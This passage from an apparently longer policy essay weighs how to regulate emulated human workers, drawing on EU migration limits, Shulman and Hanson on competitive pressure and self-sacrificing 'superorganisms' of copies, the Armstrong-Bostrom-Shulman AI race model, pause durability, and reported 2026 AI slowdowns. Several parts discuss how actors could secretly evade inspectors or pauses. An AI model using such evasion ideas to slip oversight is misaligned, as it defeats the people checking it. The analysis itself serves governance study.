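The European limits applied to employees but not to the self-employed, so some people relabelled themselves as self-employed. Ulceluse and Kahanec (2022), in *Eastward enlargements of the European Union, transitional arrangements and self-employment*, cite an earlier finding that the number of self-employed Poles in Austria quadrupled between 2003 and 2005. Their own study found that when the limits ended, the self-employed share fell by roughly four percentage points among workers from Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007 under the same formula, but the estimate is imprecise.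 They found no clear overall effect for the eight countries that joined in 2004. A cap on emulated employees would invite the same evasion, with copies selling their services as independent businesses or software products. Regulators would have to count the hours that copies run, regardless of their contract type.

Opening a labour market can also make hidden workers visible. According to the European Commission, up to 40% of those who registered in Britain in 2004 may already have been in the country. If unregistered copies came forward each time a cap rose, regulators could mistake them for a surge of new copies and halt the release unnecessarily.

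### How European governments used the brake

A country that had opened its market could ask the Commission to suspend free access, or in an urgent case suspend it first. Spain, then in a deep slump, had admitted Romanian workers freely since 2009 but closed its market to new ones in July 2011. In approving this, the European Commission (2011) cited a Spanish unemployment rate of 21.0%, against an EU average of 9.4%. Fic and colleagues thought it would be hard for any country to show that migration from the new members had done its labour market much harm, and noted that there was no agreed definition of a "serious disturbance". Regulators of emulated labour should decide in advance whether a recession that copies did not cause justifies halting releases.

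Switzerland, which is outside the EU but has its own agreement with it, decides whether to reimpose limits based on the number of arrivals, which leaves less room for dispute. Barker reports that Switzerland opened its labour market to Croatians in 2022, reimposed quotas for 2023 and 2024 because so many had come, and planned to remove all limits in 2027.

Spain's reversal applied only to newcomers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2012* (2012), which extended it, exempted Romanians who were working in Spain or registered there as jobseekers on 12 August 2011. The equivalent for emulations would be to let existing copies keep their jobs. The policy was easier for Spain, because people who lost their work could go home. The Commission estimated in 2008 that about half of those who had come to Britain from the eight countries since 2004 had already left. A copy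 who loses her job has no home country to return to, and somebody has to pay for every hour she runs.

### Where the comparison fails

The number of possible migrants was limited. By 2009, about 1.8% of the eight countries' people had moved to the older members since enlargement, adding 0.4% to the older members' population. Britain's forecast was wrong by a factor of five, and the country absorbed the difference. Only the supply of computers would limit the number of copies of Ann, so a similar mistake could be far larger.

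Barker explains that the European limits also gave the new members' economies a chance to catch up, which would reduce workers' incentive to leave. With emulations, the gap between human wages and the cost of running an emulation would widen as computers got cheaper. If computing per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a running cost of $10 would fall to about 61 cents over a seven-year schedule. Removing the last cap would then push the wage towards 61 cents, rather than the $10 the schedule's designers had expected. A schedule for emulations would have to be short, or keep some cap or tax in place at the end.

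Distance also helped the Europeans, because a Polish builder had to be in Munich to work on a house there. Many people also chose a country for its language or because they had relatives in it. An emulated lawyer could work for a client in Munich from a data centre anywhere, so the 20% that Fic and colleagues attribute to restrictions is probably a poor guide to how much emulated work would move. A client who did not want to pay $99 an hour in a country with a cap could send the work to what Hanson called a "free wage zone".

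## Whether rivals would hold back

Shulman argues that if emulations let an economy double within weeks, a single country with looser limits than its neighbours could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might drop their restrictions to avoid falling behind. If they kept them, the less regulated country might spread its own values anyway, by force if necessary. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994 about bans on the technology itself. He wrote that without a world government or strong agreements between many states, some country would eventually develop emulations, so a ban would only postpone the transition.

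### What a few months' lead is worth

Two hypothetical countries start with economies of equal size. One admits emulated workers without limit and its economy doubles every month, while the other keeps its caps and barely grows. After six months, the first economy is about 2⁶ = 64 times as large as the second.

If the cautious country lifts its caps after three months and its economy then doubles as quickly as its rival's, it stays at an eighth of the rival's size. A government that expects to abandon its caps eventually therefore has a reason to abandon them at once.

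| Time the faster economy takes to double | Its lead after six months | Lead it keeps if the other country follows after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 8,192-fold | 91-fold |
| One month | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| Nine months | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Two years | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles every month, and no economy in history has come close to that rate. Copies need computers to run on, and computers need factories, power stations and mines. AI chips are probably the fastest-growing of these inputs today. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of computing power doubled about every seven and a half months in 2025, and that sales now double about every nine months. Buyers achieved this partly by spending 68% more each year, which a whole economy cannot do.

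A chip now spends around three months in the factory, so the first copies hired to make more computers would wait at least that long for results, though emulated engineers might later find much faster ways to build things. An economy that doubled every nine months would still be growing faster than any country's ever has, but there would be time to negotiate.

The lead would also start small. If emulations at first did a thousandth of a country's work, they would need ten doublings to match everyone else's output. That would take ten months at Hanson's rate and seven and a half years at the rate of chip sales.

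Countries that restrict emulations would have some leverage too, because a rival that imports its chips cannot keep doubling its number of emulations if the exporters refuse to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

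Finally, if AI already does a lawyer's work for a few cents, a country that bans emulated lawyers gives up almost no growth. The pressure Shulman describes would apply to its rules for AI instead.

### Whether loyal copies would win

Shulman also thinks competition between countries would favour "superorganisms", his word for groups of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Because the members accept deletion, their employer can restart them whenever that is efficient, so they get more done than copies who want to go on living.

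Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in a war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death would horrify ordinary people, but members of a superorganism would see it as no worse than routine deletion, because the survivors could replace the dead on hardware built with the spoils. Shulman concludes that most emulations will end up in superorganisms unless some form of global governance controls the competition.

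In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military consequences beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. Soldiers with backups need not fear death, but he regarded that as cheap labour applied to war, which does not show whether attack will be easier than defence.

Hanson answered Shulman's paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that evolution and human organizations have both produced strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The staff of a firm, for example, share goals more closely than the citizens of a nation do. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that takes almost no effort to install in every copy. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and copies who adapt to different jobs may diverge in ways that are hard to detect.

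Shulman's remedy for drift is to keep restarting copies from one saved state, but each restart discards what they have learned. If one copy of Ann spends a year on shipping contracts and another spends it on divorces, there may be no easy way to merge them into one lawyer who is good at both. A single Ann who is fairly good at everything will lose clients to specialists. Hanson adds that evolution has long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

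Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values. A copy could agree before she is created that she will start with certain resources and that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. Hanson accepts that copies of one well-trained worker may fill a range of jobs and coordinate a little better as a result, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilization.

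This argument is persuasive about firms but less so about war, because contracts need a court to enforce them, and hostile states have no court that can bind them both. A reader of the post commented that copies can act as a superorganism without sharing all their values, as long as they put the orders of one command structure above their own lives. A country could therefore employ ordinary, specialized copies in its economy and keep a loyal, regularly restarted army. Its neighbours would have little to fear from its firms, but the army alone might persuade them to drop their own rules.

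### How a race makes everyone less careful

Rivals who fear one another may take risks that none of them wants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for AI races but say it can describe others in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

In the model, several teams compete to finish first. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its project succeeds and a 30% chance of disaster.

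A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

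*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the formula gives a safety level above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Knowledge changes what teams do. A team that knows only its own skill takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

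| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity both increase the danger here. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. At the lower level of enmity, though, teams that also know one another's skill are safer than teams that know only their own.

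Extra rivals can also make a race safer. Suppose each team knows only its own skill, enmity is 0.5, and *µ* is 5, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little. Their percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the model covers one race with one winner, and teams in it cannot watch a rival and respond. Several countries could run emulations side by side, so coming second might be much less bad than the model assumes at its highest level of enmity.

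The model suggests that a race to emulate brains would be safer before the first success than after it. At first, the team best able to scan a brain and work out the neuron models would probably win. Skipping the tests on mice might save only two to four months in a project lasting years, so *µ* would be high. Once several groups had a working file, skill would matter little, and the easiest way to get ahead would be to ignore the copying rules. With maximum enmity and full knowledge, the chance of disaster is 23% for two teams at *µ* = 4 and 96% for five teams at *µ* = 0.25. Nobody knows the true values, but after the first success there would probably be more teams and a lower *µ*.

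### What inspectors could see

Detection also gets harder after the first success. A first project would need thousands of microscopes and about 20,000 chips, and somebody would notice the orders. A person with a stolen copy needs only the chips, and the number required falls every year.

Catching a cheat would also achieve more before the first successful emulation than after it. If inspectors found an illegal scanning project, they could seize the microscopes, and the owners would have spent billions of dollars for nothing. If they found an illegal data centre after the first success, they could switch it off, but a copy of the emulation might remain on a disk in another country. Cheating would be less of a gamble by then, because anyone who stole an emulation would know that the technology worked.

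An agreement would be easier to enforce if countries made it before anyone had a human emulation. It would also be easier to accept, since nobody would yet have to give up a working emulation or decide what to do with emulated people who were already running. But it would be hard to get governments to negotiate about something that may be decades away. If they waited for a convincing monkey emulation, a treaty would have more political support, but they would have less time to negotiate it before a human emulation arrived.

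If inspectors told each country how close the other was to success, the race model suggests that this knowledge could make both take more risks. Yet Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. A treaty could let inspectors certify that a site was not scanning human brains while forbidding them to report anything else they learned there. Shulman's joint teams of emulated inspectors, reset after each visit, would suit this work, but they could not exist before the first successful emulation.

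### How long a pause would last

Even a pause that everyone can monitor may end because a government changes or a company loses patience. Suppose it collapses at a constant rate of one in twelve a month, so that it lasts a year on average. The chance that it is still in force after *t* months is:

2.718^(−*t*/12)

After 12 months this is about 37%. If the danger came only once a month, such as at a vote, the chance would be (11/12)¹², or about 35%.

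At this rate of collapse, planning a longer pause would add little time. A pause planned for one year would last 7.6 months on average, and one planned for ten years would last 12 months.

| Average time to collapse | Still in force after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 5 years | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 10 years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 100 years | 99% | 95% | 90% |

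A ten-year delay needs an agreement stable enough to last about a century on average. Every country that could break it adds to the risk. If any one of ten countries could end the pause by leaving, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaving each year, the pause would last about ten years on average and have a 37% chance of surviving its first decade.

The rate of violations may change over time. It could fall as people get used to a rule and stop questioning it, or rise as the temptation to break it grows. For emulations, the temptation would probably grow as running costs fell. One violation doesn't always end a pause, as the history of biology shows.

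### Gene splicing, cloning and edited babies

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended resuming most of the work, with safeguards matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

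Researchers largely kept to the pause. A laboratory that ignored it might have made a discovery first, but it would have had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed it. The NIH also paid for much of the research in the United States, so it could punish violations by withdrawing funding. At a collapse rate of one-twelfth per month, a pause would have had a 14% chance of lasting the two years. This one probably held because it covered a small field and scientists could see how it would end.

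States seeking weapons did not need to publish their research. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a huge weapons programme that included genetic engineering. Western governments obtained firm evidence of its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A government that wanted emulated soldiers or weapons designers would have the same reason for secrecy, though it would have to hide more equipment.

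The success of bans on human cloning is weak evidence that a ban on copying emulations would hold. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of human babies, and nobody has shown that they have produced one. Technical obstacles may not fully explain this, since scientists in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Hardly anyone would gain by breaking the ban, because a cloned child starts with none of the original's skills and takes two decades to grow up. A DNA test comparing the child with the donor could also expose the cloning. By contrast, an emulated lawyer could start earning the day she was created, and her clients might never learn that she was an emulation.

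In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The organizers of an international summit had called such an attempt irresponsible in 2015. The work didn't require a large facility, and most other scientists did not find out until after the twins were born. He revealed the violation himself because he hoped for fame. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

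When He Jiankui defied the objections to editing embryos, no wave of edited babies followed, and the objections persisted. But his experiments produced three children, and nobody could copy those children. Someone who secretly made an emulation to earn wages would have no reason to announce it and could have thousands of copies at work before anyone noticed.

### The AI slowdowns of 2026

AI is a closer comparison than biology because AI models, like emulations, are valuable software that anyone with the file and enough chips can run. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement calling on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

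Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI labs to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. OpenAI had nevertheless paused its training that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced the pause.

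A company that pauses after an accident may resume once it has fixed the immediate fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the AI industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic had said that a pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

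On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

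Huamani reports that the subscribers object only to an agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself. In the race model, however, an agreement is safer because it can keep all the companies from cutting corners, whereas a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

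The subscribers have a point about cartels. In the lawyers' example, a few companies that agreed to limit emulated labour would protect human wages and earn billions of dollars. A court could not easily tell whether they acted for safety or for money. Any agreement between emulation projects to go slowly would therefore be safer from lawsuits if a statute set the limits and regulators enforced them.

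### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic then slowed down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's file from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

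Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project of only two or three days' delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both can be right, because rivals may gain up to six weeks in the market for new models while Anthropic's researchers keep making progress with the models they already have.

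The waiting period may matter more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. Amodei wants legislation to set the wait at 60 to 90 days initially.

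According to Gould and Bostock, the effect is modest because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A rule that delayed each new version of an emulation would have the same weakness if a project could keep copying the old one.

Replying to another forum post, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic was giving up more than six weeks of pretraining, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work. That move could matter more for safety than the delay.

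Outsiders learned of the delay because Amodei told them. A competitor could announce the same delay and secretly continue. Its data centres might look just as busy either way, because the chips can also serve customers or run other experiments. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside every leading company, with roughly the access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could check whether an emulation project was running only its licensed copies, but they would have to be present at every site.

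### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the passage StanislavKrym quotes. If they paused alone for longer than that, they would probably lose the lead. Amodei gives this as one reason stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, so a slowdown in America alone could not last long enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

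Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue even as President Trump publicly rejected limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* covers the agreement reached at that month's summit. A channel for reporting accidents is easy to accept because neither country has to give anything up. But either government could still hide an embarrassing accident, and the other might never know.

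The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

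An army that broke the Shenzhen promise might react faster in battle, and its enemy would struggle to prove that no human had approved a strike. Anthropic's loose model for a pause was the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but inspectors could check those by counting missiles and visiting the factories. A treaty on scanning human brains would be closer to that model than the Shenzhen promise is, because the microscopes, like missiles, are large, numerous and hard to replace. The resemblance would end once somebody finished a scan, because the resulting file could be copied.
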